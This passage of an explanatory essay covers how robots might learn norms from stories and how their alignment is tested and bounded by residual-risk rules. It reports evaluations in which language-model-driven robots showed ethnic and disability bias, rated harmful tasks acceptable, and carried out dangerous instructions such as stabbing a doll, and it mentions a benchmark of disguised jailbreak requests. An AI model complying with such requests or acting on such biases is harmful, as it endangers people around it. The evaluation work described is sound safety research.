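*Goofus and Gallant* makes this easy, but most fiction is less helpful. Vice cited Robin Hood, a criminal who is also the hero, and the Bible, whose values don't all fit the present.

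Riedl replied that he would use every available story from a culture, including those with anti-heroes, because more examples make it easier to find the "average behavior". He dislikes curating the stories because it implies that "the curator knows better than all of society what is right".

Averaging deals with the occasional outlaw, but it can't correct a bias that the stories share. In the example above, half the stories would still be about robberies if there were ten times as many, and the machine would only become more confident of the wrong figure. Averaging doesn't settle disagreements either. If half of a town's stories show customers letting elderly people go first and half don't, the average doesn't represent a norm that the town shares.

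Moreno called the choice of stories a political question and expected people to make judgements at every point in building such a system. Quixote's designers, for example, drew the plot graph for Pharmacy World themselves.

In *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, a forum discussion of the 2016 paper, a reader suggested starting the machine, like a child, on tales in which good and evil are obvious, and giving it stories that break moral rules only once it had a secure moral base. Tice and colleagues' results with language models suggest the opposite order, since bad examples did more harm late in training than early, though those examples described AI systems rather than human outlaws.

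Cultures also differ, and Riedl told Popular Science, in *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?*, that AI has to adopt the values of a particular society. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, make this part of their definition, under which an agent conforms to the norms that a given group of people expects in a given context. But the people in one pharmacy queue may belong to several groups. Al Nahian and colleagues also warn that behaviour that was once normal may no longer be acceptable. A designer could use only recent, local stories, but that leaves fewer to average and is a form of the curation that Riedl wanted to avoid.

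### From a sentence to a movement

The fourth premise is easiest to defend in text games, where the agent's actions are already phrases. It is harder to defend for a car or a robot arm, which needs quantities that stories don't include.

Stories often leave out physical details that a robot needs in order to act. In one of Wu and Lin's simulations, a car drives faster than the traffic around it, and badly injured cats sometimes lie in its path. The task reward covers only collisions with other cars and driving straight, so it gives the car no reason to avoid the cats. A storyteller would say that the driver steered around the cat, but not how far ahead she began to turn or whether there was a car beside her. Wu and Lin's records of human behaviour can at least indicate when to change lanes. A story about a customer picking up a glass bottle may likewise leave out how hard he squeezed it.

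Quixote leaves the movements to reinforcement learning, which is reasonable if the designer has a good simulation and it doesn't matter how the robot moves. Sometimes it does matter, because a robot could complete the event "hand the money to the pharmacist" by thrusting its arm at her face. The premise therefore holds better for which events happen than for how the robot carries them out.

### Protagonists and unjust norms

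In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl agreed with the host that his method copies the protagonist's behaviour. He named the system after Don Quixote, who, he told WABE in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, read medieval literature and decided to become a knight. Copying a protagonist can go wrong, as it does in Cervantes's novel when Don Quixote, imitating the heroes of his books, attacks windmills that he takes for giants.

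Averaging over many protagonists would remove most of the knights, but the way protagonists usually behave can still be wrong. Suppose shopkeepers in a town customarily serve one ethnic group last. Stories set there will show customers stepping in front of members of that group, and a robot that learned from the stories will do the same.

Riedl makes a narrower claim in his later work. He separates two aims in his 2022 slides, which appear in the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023). Value alignment keeps an agent from behaving contrary to human values. Normative alignment biases an AI system towards output that conforms to what a society and culture expect. Al Nahian and colleagues call their work normative alignment and describe it as an approach to descriptive ethics, which records what a group accepts without judging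 whether the group is right.

With this aim, the fifth step is only that a robot that acts as characters usually do will act as people expect. That is much easier to defend, but it leaves out the inference from accepted conduct to good conduct. Al Nahian and colleagues also call normative alignment a subset of value alignment, which doesn't quite fit the example of the town, where following the norm violates a value.

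Other researchers look at how to check whether norms match values and how to fix mismatches. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, study systems of people and machines in which the governing norms can stop matching the members' values as members join, leave or change their minds. They propose revising the norms or influencing the values to restore the match. A designer could use the relative alignment score of Sierra and colleagues, which *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) also uses, to compare a norm of serving customers in order of arrival with one of serving them by ethnic group. Stories can supply the norms for such a comparison, but somebody still has to choose the value to judge them by.

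This objection also applies to the other methods. A robot can learn what customers do by watching them and what viewers prefer from their comparisons, but neither is necessarily right, and rules can reflect the prejudices of whoever wrote them. People therefore have a reason to review what a robot has learned, whichever method it learned from.

### Four ways to teach the errand

Researchers have no settled way to rank these methods. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* uses the philosophy of norms to try to get closer to a criterion for those that use reinforcement learning. The methods compare as follows on the pharmacy errand.

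| Method | What people must supply | What the robot learns | What the method assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Instructions such as "pay before leaving" | Which actions the rules require or forbid | The rules cover the situation, and the robot can tell when one applies | It pays but pushes in, because no rule mentions the queue |
| Demonstrations | Visits to the shop that the robot can watch | A reward that explains the visits | People's behaviour mostly reflects their values, and the robot can detect what matters to them | It concludes that its owner likes walking |
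| Comparisons | Choices between pairs of clips | A score for each way of doing the errand | The clips differ in ways that matter, and the viewer can rank them | It never learns that theft is bad, because the customer pays in every clip |
| Stories | Accounts of the errand from many people | Which events usually happen, and in what order | Writers mention what matters, and the robot matches events to the right actions | It pushes in because the writers left out the queue, or it counts picking up the box as buying it |

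Al Nahian and colleagues note that demonstrations take time and money to collect, and Wu and Lin worry that demonstrations of a specific task will come from only a few people, whose habits may bias the result. Stories can come from many people, including those who can't program or leave the house. But a storyteller can invent events, whereas a demonstration records something that happened.

Stories are most useful for events that are rare or too dangerous to stage. If the pharmacist collapses behind the counter, the robot should stop waiting for its turn and get help. Few owners could demonstrate this, and a designer might not think to write a rule for it, but somebody may well have told a story about it. Stories also keep events in order, which matters for norms such as paying before leaving.

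Stories can also give reasons. A language model can read these, but Quixote doesn't use them because its plot graph has no place for them. "She let him go first because he was bleeding" would become "she let him go first", and the robot couldn't tell that it needn't do the same for everyone.

The norms that stories teach seem to matter to the people around a robot. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the humanoid robot iCub violated privacy, freedom or social norms. Participants found the violations of social norms the least acceptable.

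A robot can't learn what one particular owner wants from a crowd's stories. Even if the patient added a story in which the robot hides the label on her medicine from her daughter, hiding it would earn the robot only about 0.17 points if no other story mentioned it (Quixote's base reward of 10, divided by 60 stories). An extra step loses the robot 1 point, so it wouldn't take even one to protect her privacy. A correction from her, or a rule, would work better.

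### A robot that talks about values

Narrative can also affect how people see a robot, whether or not the robot has learned any values. Pusceddu and colleagues seated each of 17 students and researchers from Ghent University between two Furhats, robot heads with projected faces. Participants looked at images that represented values and chose which of two keywords better described the images. Each robot then announced its own choice, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers used 21 sets of images for which respondents to an online survey had shown no clear preference between the keywords.

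In each of the three rounds, the robots also described a picture. One robot, which the researchers called value-aware, connected the picture with human experience. For a picture of a parent and child, it talked about parenthood and how wonderful it is to have someone take care of you. The other robot mentioned the hug, the smiles and the pastel colours. The design draws on a theory that people's beliefs shape the narratives they use to interpret events. But both robots followed a script, and neither had learned anything from stories.

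Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the value-aware robot. They rated it as more loyal (4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale) and somewhat higher in "purity", which covers self-discipline. Ratings for care, fairness and authority did not differ significantly. Participants mostly looked at the screen while a robot described a picture, but they looked at the value-aware robot more than at the other one.

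They were not significantly more likely to take its advice. The counts below follow from the percentages that Pusceddu and colleagues report.

| Who disagreed with the participant | Trials | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 (22.7%) |

Two robots that agreed with each other had far more influence than one that talked about values. Participants seemed to take longer to give their final answers when both robots disagreed with them, although the overall test for differences in response time narrowly missed significance. Both keywords suited the images, so changing an answer didn't mean giving up a value. The experiment also had a small sample, drew its participants from people who worked or studied in the building where it took place, and didn't include a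 comparison with groups made up only of people.

Just a few scripted sentences made a robot seem more loyal. But a robot could speak movingly about caring for the sick and then rob a pharmacy, so its speech is poor evidence of what it will do. Pusceddu and colleagues warn that people could use such robots to manipulate users, though they also think a robot's disagreement might make someone who is being scammed stop and think.

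### Combining the sources

Frazier and colleagues present learning from stories as a complement to imitation and preference learning. The scores from the errand show how one method can make up for another's failure, for example when a written rule against leaving with unpaid goods is added to the faulty version of Quixote that counts picking up the box as paying.

| Route | Rule only | Faulty story rewards only | Both |
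|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the medicine | Forbidden | 102 | Forbidden |
| Push in front and pay | 89 | 99 | 99 |
| Queue and pay | 85 | 101.7 | 101.7 |

The robot pushes into the queue when it has only the rule, and steals when it has only the faulty story rewards. With both, it queues and pays, because the rule prevents theft and the story rewards make waiting worthwhile.

The rule works here because it removes an option instead of only lowering its score. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that a sum of task and norm rewards is hard to tune, because one reward can dominate the other, or the agent can settle on a compromise that neither follows the norms nor finishes the task. If a rule forbids theft outright, the agent can't steal, however much time it would save.

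Demonstrations could then teach the robot how to hold a bottle, and the patient's comparisons and corrections could teach it which brand she likes and who may see the label. Her choices should probably apply only within the rules and shared norms. Otherwise, an owner in a hurry could train her robot to cut in line. But a robot that always puts shared norms first would follow the unjust custom in the town described above, so people need some way to overrule a norm.

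Combining methods helps only if they fail in different ways. If the rule against leaving with unpaid goods relies on the same faulty program that records picking up the box as buying it, the robot will treat the stolen medicine as paid for, and theft will again have the highest score.

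## How can a robot's alignment be checked, and how much misalignment is acceptable?

Before a robot goes to a real pharmacy, somebody has to check whether its rules, demonstrations or stories have worked. Watching it run the errand hundreds of times would help, but that takes a long time and puts other customers at risk. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a short set of questions, similar to a driving test, that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones.

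### Aligned to within ε

Brown and colleagues measure misalignment by how much a person loses when a robot acts for her. They compare the most reward she could expect from a state, by her own reward function, with what she can expect if the robot follows its policy. The robot is aligned to within ε (epsilon, a number that the tester chooses) if

V(best policy, *s*) − V(robot's policy, *s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*

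If ε is zero, the robot is exactly aligned. Suppose the patient gives 100 points for the medicine and takes off 1 point per step, 20 points for pushing in and 50 points for stealing. (The published definition also lets later rewards count for less, which this example ignores.)

| What the robot does | Value to the patient | Loss compared with the best route |
|---|---|---|
| Queues and pays | 85 | 0 |
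| Queues and pays, with a three-step detour | 82 | 3 |
| Pushes in front and pays | 69 | 16 |
| Steals the medicine | 42 | 43 |

When ε is 5, only the two robots that queue count as aligned. When ε is 20, the robot that pushes in also counts as aligned, and when ε is 50, the robot that steals does too.

The condition must hold in every state, so a robot that behaves well on most visits can still fail. For example, a robot that queues when the shop is busy but steals whenever the pharmacist is in the back room fails if the theft leaves the patient worse off by more than ε.

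### How two questions can be enough

A tester could ask for the robot's reward function and compare it with the patient's, but different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. The robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is best under its reward function is also best under the patient's.

The test can be short if the robot is rational, meaning that it always does what scores best by its own reward function, and if that function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. Suppose the features are steps, pushing in and theft, and the robot takes off *c* points per step, *p* for pushing in and *t* for stealing. The tester shows it clips of the three routes (queueing, pushing in and stealing) and asks which it prefers. Queueing takes four more steps than pushing in and seven more than stealing, so the robot prefers queueing to pushing in only if *p* > 4*c*, and to stealing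 only if *t* > 7*c*.

A robot that gets both questions right will queue and pay in this shop, whatever its exact weights. A robot with the original reward, where *p* and *t* are zero, gets both wrong, and one that loses 10 points for theft but nothing for pushing in gets only one right. A third question could check that the robot prefers the errand to staying at home.

Each answer rules out a range of possible weights, and the tester can drop any question whose answer follows from the others. For example, a robot whose weights penalize extra steps and satisfy *p* > 4*c* would also queue in a shop where pushing in saves only two steps, so the tester doesn't need to ask about that shop.

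In one of Brown and colleagues' simulations, a robot crosses an island to a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each square of land and 50 for each square of water. Two comparisons are enough to verify the alignment of any rational robot in this simulation. One tests whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep wandering, and the other tests whether it prefers land to water.

People can rarely write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from comparisons between clips of a simulated car. They collected 100 comparisons from a simulated person, and a test using only six of them separated aligned reward functions from misaligned ones without a mistake. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's answers was right 72% of the time.

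### What fails without the assumptions

A test built from known features can miss an unknown one, and so can a reward learned from those features. If no feature records who sees the label on a patient's medicine, a robot that shows the label to the patient's daughter can still answer every test question correctly.

The weighted sum lets the tester extend a few answers to cases that nobody asked about. But a robot that respects the queue for 20 steps and then ignores it would answer correctly about the 15-step errand and still push in when the wait is longer than 20 steps. Brown and colleagues point out that features can be as complex as necessary and that a neural network can learn them, so "has waited more than 20 steps" could be a feature. A weighted sum could then describe this robot, but the tester would still have to know that the test needs this feature.

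Even under both assumptions, a robot that passes in one shop may fail in another. A robot with *c* = 1, *p* = 5 and *t* = 8 passes both questions above. If the queue grows by ten steps, pushing in saves 14 steps and the robot pushes in, although the patient would still rather wait. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions could verify a robot across an infinite family of environments with the same reward. But their tester can construct any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it, so the result doesn't help someone who has only one shop and an afternoon for testing.

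Most testers can only watch what a robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment, because a robot that acts partly at random may happen to behave well every time. A robot that steals on one visit in a hundred has an 82% chance of stealing nothing in 20 visits. The tester would need to see about 300 visits without a theft to be 95% confident that the robot steals on fewer than 1% of visits.

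The assumption of rationality is especially doubtful for robots run by language models. Testers rely on it to infer what a robot will do in the shop from what it prefers in a test. If the assumption is false, a robot can give all the right answers in the test and still take the medicine.

### Asking language models for judgements

Researchers still test robots driven by language models mostly by asking the models for judgements, because this is quick and safe. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) described a robot's job to a language model, such as patrolling a building or cleaning an office. They then added a personal characteristic and measured the probability the model assigned to each option. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, an open model small enough to run without a cloud service.

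Mistral 7B gave a probability of at least 0.7 to treating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people as a high security risk. GPT-3.5 usually gave harmful options a probability near zero, but was highly confident in the exceptions. It assigned low trust to mute people. When choosing whom to ask to cook dinner, it strongly favoured people without disabilities, even where the disability didn't affect cooking. It also predicted a dirty office for people described as "gypsy" but not "Romani", so a single word could change how a robot treats someone.

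Both models tended to give white and able-bodied people a low priority for rescue, so the bias did not always favour powerful groups. Azeem and colleagues put a personal characteristic into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant, so their figures show what can happen when a robot has this information, but not how often it would have it.

They also gave several models a list of 31 harmful tasks, including theft and taking away someone's mobility aid, and asked whether each was acceptable and how difficult it would be. They consider a model unsafe for a general-purpose robot if it rates even one harmful task as acceptable, and every model they tested failed this standard. They compare it to the standard for new aircraft, where engineers assume a design is unsafe if a critical part fails in early tests.

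This is a demanding standard, but a reasonable one for a machine that accepts any instruction in ordinary language. Another of Azeem and colleagues' criteria, which fails a model for rating a harmful task as feasible, is harder to defend. A robot with arms can take a walking frame from its owner, and a model that recognises this has made no moral mistake. The criterion makes more sense for the four tasks they class as impossible, such as picking out criminals by their appearance, because a robot whose model rates that task as feasible will accuse innocent people.

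Both models in the discrimination test are now old, and newer tests focus more on the robot's body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to Sermanet and colleagues' benchmark. Models have to judge the risk of injury in written scenarios, recognise a danger as it develops in a video, and respect the limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use.

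According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, the major models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all broke at least 30% of the limits when they had to combine them with physics and visual input. Jindal and colleagues also report a gap between the models' performance on text and on other kinds of input. This gap matters for the test by Azeem and colleagues because their prompt told the model that it would receive accurate descriptions of what the robot saw, which a real robot may not get.

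Google says its 2026 models are safer. Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2 along with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot through a whole task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says such a model has to enforce safety limits, monitor its surroundings, recognise physically impossible tasks and ask a person when something is unclear. Google also reports that the model halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

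The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, raised the share of tasks completed safely by 43% near people and 33% near obstacles, according to company figures in kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*. These gains are hard to judge without a starting rate, because a 43% rise could take a robot from 20% to 29% or from 65% to 93%.

Google also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred disguised requests meant to trick a robot's model into doing something dangerous. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. But Argon is a separate model that helped train Gemini Robotics 2.5, so the 99.5% doesn't show how well the model that moves the robot would resist.

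### Testing what a robot does

Many semantic-safety scores, including the one in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), measure only whether a model's verdicts match people's. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that such verdicts can't fully show how a robot responds to risk. Its tests also cover whether the robot should recover by itself or let a person take over.

A robot can make the right judgement and still do harm. It may recognise that glass is fragile but grip it too hard, or fail to see a child behind a trolley. A dangerous task can also consist of steps that each look harmless, such as fetching bleach, fetching ammonia and filling a bucket.

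RoboHarm tested conduct directly, using a pair of real robot arms. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* reports that three systems received five dangerous instructions 20 times each: stab a baby doll, heat a can of compressed air, put a screwdriver into a toaster, put a power bank in water, and mix bleach with ammonia.

| System | Safety refusals in 100 trials | Dangerous tasks completed |
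|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 20 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 (Ai2) | 0 | 6 |

All 20 of Fable's refusals were in the baby doll task. It never refused to heat the can, and it heated it in 16 of 20 trials. The danger of a knife near a baby is obvious, but recognizing the danger of a hot aerosol can takes some knowledge of physics. Fable could probably explain that danger if asked, so testing only what a model says can miss unsafe behavior. Astra stabbed the doll in 17 of the 19 trials in which it didn't refuse.

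MolmoAct2 did the least harm, but mostly because it failed at the tasks. It cannot refuse in words, so making it more skilful could make it more dangerous.

The physical test was also limited, because it used only five scenes and one wording for each instruction. If the trials are independent, a robot that refuses 20 times out of 20 could still comply up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. Results can also vary greatly with conditions. In Robocurve's tests, described in Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, robots exceeded the accepted level of risk 27% of the time, and 88% of the time when the researchers blurred the camera images.

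### Is full alignment impossible?

None of these tests could show that a robot will never act against human values, and van Lier and colleagues argue that nobody can build such a robot. Setting aside moral agents, which they doubt anyone can build, they consider giving a robot a moral framework and find four challenges:

1. Somebody has to choose the framework, and they may not represent everyone.
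2. A small set of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a larger set may contain conflicts.
3. People's values change over time.
4. Engineers may be unable to encode or teach values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible both in theory and in practice. They say that the people in charge might leave out some views and that engineers might fail to encode the framework, but this doesn't prove that at least one of these failures must happen.

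The problem of choosing who decides comes closest to proving that full alignment is impossible. If a patient thinks her daughter must not see the prescriptions and the daughter thinks she must see them, neither a robot nor a human nurse can satisfy both. But this rules out full alignment only if it means agreement with everybody's values at once. A robot could still be fully aligned with principles that people had chosen by a fair procedure, which is what Gabriel proposes.

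Choosing a robot's values is a dilemma, but neither option guarantees a mistake, because a robot may interpret a broad value correctly and a rule about priorities may settle a conflict. Changing values are less of a problem for a robot that keeps learning, though it will often lag behind. Whether engineers can fully encode values is an open empirical question. The results so far are discouraging, but they can't prove that it is impossible.

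So the four challenges prove that alignment is difficult, but impossible only in one very demanding sense. This distinction may not matter much in practice. Suppose each morally significant decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going against people's values. The chance of at least one such incident is 63% after 1,000 decisions and over 99.99% after 10,000. Van Lier and colleagues' argument requires only that incidents keep happening, which large numbers of robots would make almost certain.

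### When is misalignment acceptable?

Van Lier and colleagues also object to the aim of making a robot as aligned as possible, because a very closely aligned robot may still do something unacceptable. Azeem and colleagues cite the researcher Khlaaf's related point that a system can meet its intended goals without being safe.

The ε definition has this weakness because its values are averages over possible outcomes. Suppose a robot that serves coffee in a care home has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scalding a resident with each cup, and a scald loses 100,000 points. Its average loss is 1 point per cup, the same as for a robot that never scalds anyone but loses 1 point per cup by taking an unnecessary step. Under this definition, the two robots are equally well aligned, but residents would probably disagree.

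Van Lier and colleagues therefore want designers to ask when misalignment is acceptable. They judge this by the residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after designers have applied all their alignment and safety measures. They compare robots to a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, but she can make sure they don't fall far or land on something hard.

On this view, misalignment is acceptable if the residual risk is limited, justified and open to revision. A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. What matters is how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible and whether small harms add up. A care home might tolerate a robot that drops towels twice a week, but not one that very rarely causes a fatal burn.

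A risk is justified only if it is distributed fairly. Even a small risk may be wrong if the managers save money while the residents suffer the burns. The residents' agreement isn't enough to justify the risk if they lack information or have nowhere else to live.

People must also be able to revise the assessment as circumstances change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that was once safe but now burns children because of rising temperatures.

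### A care-home robot in four stages

Rachman and colleagues imagine an understaffed care home in 2036, where humanoid robots carry coffee and laundry, make beds and bring residents water for their pills. Under Van Lier and colleagues' framework, such a robot would go through four stages.

In the first, system alignment, engineers make the robot reliable, test it and disclose what they don't know about it. They also match its appearance to its abilities, so that people can anticipate what it will do. People live safely with dogs because they know roughly what a dog can do, even though dogs don't share their values. A humanoid's eyes and warm voice suggest that it would notice a resident choking. If it wouldn't, the engineers should remove the misleading features or demonstrate the robot's limits to staff and residents.

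The next step is context alignment, in which a group that might include nurses, regulators and ethicists lists what could go wrong in this home. For instance, a confused resident might take the robot for a nurse and ask how many pills to swallow. The group can accept a risk, set conditions or reject the use. It might let the robot carry laundry, let it serve drinks only below a certain temperature and keep it away from baths.

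The group could also adapt the building, perhaps with a separate corridor for robots. Van Lier and colleagues advise against this if people would do the job better, since the changes can burden workers and make the building less accessible. If the robot isn't good enough, it goes back to the engineers.

Benchmark scores would help this group only to a limited extent. *ARC* points out that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Existing standards may not settle that either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or social and ethical questions.

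During normative alignment, the robot starts to learn on the job, and the home gradually gives it more duties. It might begin in the laundry and later move to the residents' corridors. Suppose it learns that it can finish sooner by entering rooms without knocking. Overworked staff may welcome this, while residents object to the loss of privacy. Staff, residents and others with a stake in the home decide which habits are acceptable. Their decisions set the "authorized envelope", the range of behaviour that the robot may learn.

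Individual alignment begins when a person takes such a robot into a private home. The robot could learn how its owner likes her tea, but the envelope still applies, so it couldn't learn to walk in without knocking. Van Lier and colleagues model the other safeguards on the rules for keeping pets. Owners of specialised robots might need a licence, insurance would cover injuries, and a monitoring team could remove a malfunctioning robot from the home.

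This order works well for a museum, where staff can supervise the robot and visitors can leave. It works less well for a care home, where the residents would live with the robot's early mistakes and might be too frail to get out of its way. A company that followed the stages in order could still expose vulnerable people to most of the risk, which the framework's requirement of justification is supposed to prevent. A less sensitive place, such as a hotel laundry, would be a better starting point.

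### The residual-risk duty in the EU AI Act

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. As van Lier and colleagues explain, it requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to ensure that the system's residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider has to consider the system's intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the care home, such misuse might include a visitor telling the robot to lift a resident out of bed.

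This duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The date for a care robot therefore depends on how the law classifies it, and Article 9(5) does not apply to robots that aren't high-risk.

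The Act does not fully settle what makes a risk acceptable. The AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also leaves this to organisations, communities and regulators. Van Lier and colleagues propose their conditions to fill this gap. A provider could use them to explain its decision, but the Act doesn't adopt them as a test of compliance.

### Who sets the threshold?

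A critic could say that the gap remains. Van Lier and colleagues want designers to reduce risks "as far as reasonably possible" and set "credible" limits, but somebody has to decide when a risk is low enough. If a care-home robot serves 200 cups of coffee a day and scalds a resident once in every 100,000 cups, the home can expect a scald about every 500 days. One expert group might accept this because tired staff spill coffee too, while another might reject it because the residents are frail. Both could consult the residents, publish their reasons and promise to review the decision, and the framework wouldn't show which group was right.

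Van Lier and colleagues also leave open who would oversee the stages and what legislation would make companies follow them. Without an answer, a manufacturer could appoint its own experts and approve its own robot.

The objection shows that the framework is incomplete. No single threshold would suit both dropped towels and scalds, so people have to make some of these decisions case by case. Even with Brown and colleagues' much more precise definition, the tester has to choose ε. The framework still rules out some bad arguments. A company can't defend a risk of irreversible harm merely by saying that the risk is small, or impose a risk on residents merely because the managers have accepted it.

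A care home could leave less room for discretion by setting the maximum acceptable scald rate before the trial and letting residents vote on it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the home would have to serve about 300,000 cups without a scald, which would take more than four years at 200 cups a day. It could gather the evidence faster by combining its results with those of other homes, or it could lower the risk by serving the coffee lukewarm.
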